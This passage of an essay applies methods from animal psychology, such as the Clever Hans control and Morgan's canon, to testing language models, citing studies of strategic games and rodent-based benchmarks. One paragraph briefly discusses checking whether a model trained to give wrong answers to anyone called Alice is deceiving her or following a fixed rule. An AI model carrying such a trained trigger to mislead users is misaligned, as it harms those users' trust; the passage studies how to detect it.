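Andrews and Birch would look for features of a system's inner workings that it could not acquire by imitating behaviour. But researchers first need to know which features matter for consciousness, and dogs are not ideal for finding out. People and dogs probably inherited consciousness from a common ancestor, so comparing them can't show which of their shared features are essential to it. Biologists have the same difficulty saying what all life requires, because they know only of life on Earth.

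Dogs and people both have brains, bodies and hunger, but this does not show that every believer needs them. Bees and octopuses would be more informative than dogs, since their last common ancestor with us was a worm-like creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. If they evolved beliefs separately, the features their beliefs share with ours are more likely to be essential to belief. But all these animals have nervous systems and bodies to keep alive, so the comparison might not settle whether a machine without either could have beliefs.

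### Methods that carry over

Researchers can use many of the methods of animal psychology on machines, even if conclusions about animals don't apply to machines. One example is the test of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of experts apparently vouched for him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans failed. He had been responding to slight cues in the questioner's posture.

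The same control works for language models. A traveller who writes "My train's at six, isn't it?" has already supplied an answer. A researcher can ask the question neutrally, and then with a false hint, to see whether the model's answer follows the timetable or the hint. A correct output, like Hans's correct answers, does not show how the system produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this lesson to attempts to explain AI systems in words.

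Morgan's canon is a more general precaution that we should not attribute an animal's behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. According to *Position*, C. Lloyd Morgan was replying to the nineteenth-century naturalist George Romanes, who studied animals by "introspection by analogy", which meant imagining what he would do in their situation.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, but plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. The dog might be trying to give its owner a false belief, but a simpler explanation is that it has learned that whining at the door leads to the garden. They suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it carries on whining, it has probably learned a routine. Researchers can make similar checks on a model that has learned in training to give wrong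 answers to anyone called Alice. If it gives Alice a wrong answer even after she has shown that she knows the right one, it is probably following a fixed rule rather than trying to mislead her.

The canon is harder to apply to language models, because it isn't obvious what counts as a lower faculty in them. Finding the right pattern among billions of remembered sentences may be no simpler than working out the answer. It is often more useful to specify rival explanations and compare their predictions. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with two games.

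In one of them, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and language models played the employee, against a program that adapted to their choices. Sohail and colleagues compared three strategies of increasing sophistication:

- The player repeats whatever has paid off, without taking any account of the opponent.
- The player predicts the opponent's next choice from its past choices.
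- The player also considers how its own choices will influence the opponent.

The third strategy predicted people's choices best. The study also found signs of this kind of thinking in language models, though these varied markedly with the model's maker and size. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it outperformed them and adjusted to more sophisticated opponents. The researchers replaced the words "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with letters because models tend to favour some of the words.

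This is better evidence than a correct answer to a story about what someone believes, which a model might get right by a superficial rule. But it doesn't show that a model thinks about its opponent's beliefs, since an untested strategy might explain the results equally well. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives models less verbal help. Its tasks are based on published experiments with rodents, and the only feedback is a numerical reward.

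Controls like these guard against crediting a system with too much, but researchers can also credit it with too little. The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against treating a lack of evidence for an ability in animals as evidence that they lack it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that people who study language models often forget this. In one study they cite, people did better than models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. The dogs and wolves in the experiment with rattling cups may have been at a similar disadvantage.

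Millière and Rathkopf also object to assuming that a model lacks a real ability just because its method differs from ours. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. But a model that had learned a general method could add, even if no human used that method. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, because we know those best, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for rather than a list of requirements.

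In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) likewise want comparisons that neither overstate nor understate how similar machines are to people and animals. Exaggerating what people do can understate the similarity. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of combining human-centred definitions with an inflated view of human abilities. Hume similarly complained about theories of the mind that did not fit children or ordinary adults. People form most of their beliefs without examining their evidence, so a test that requires a machine to examine its evidence every time would imply that people have few beliefs too.
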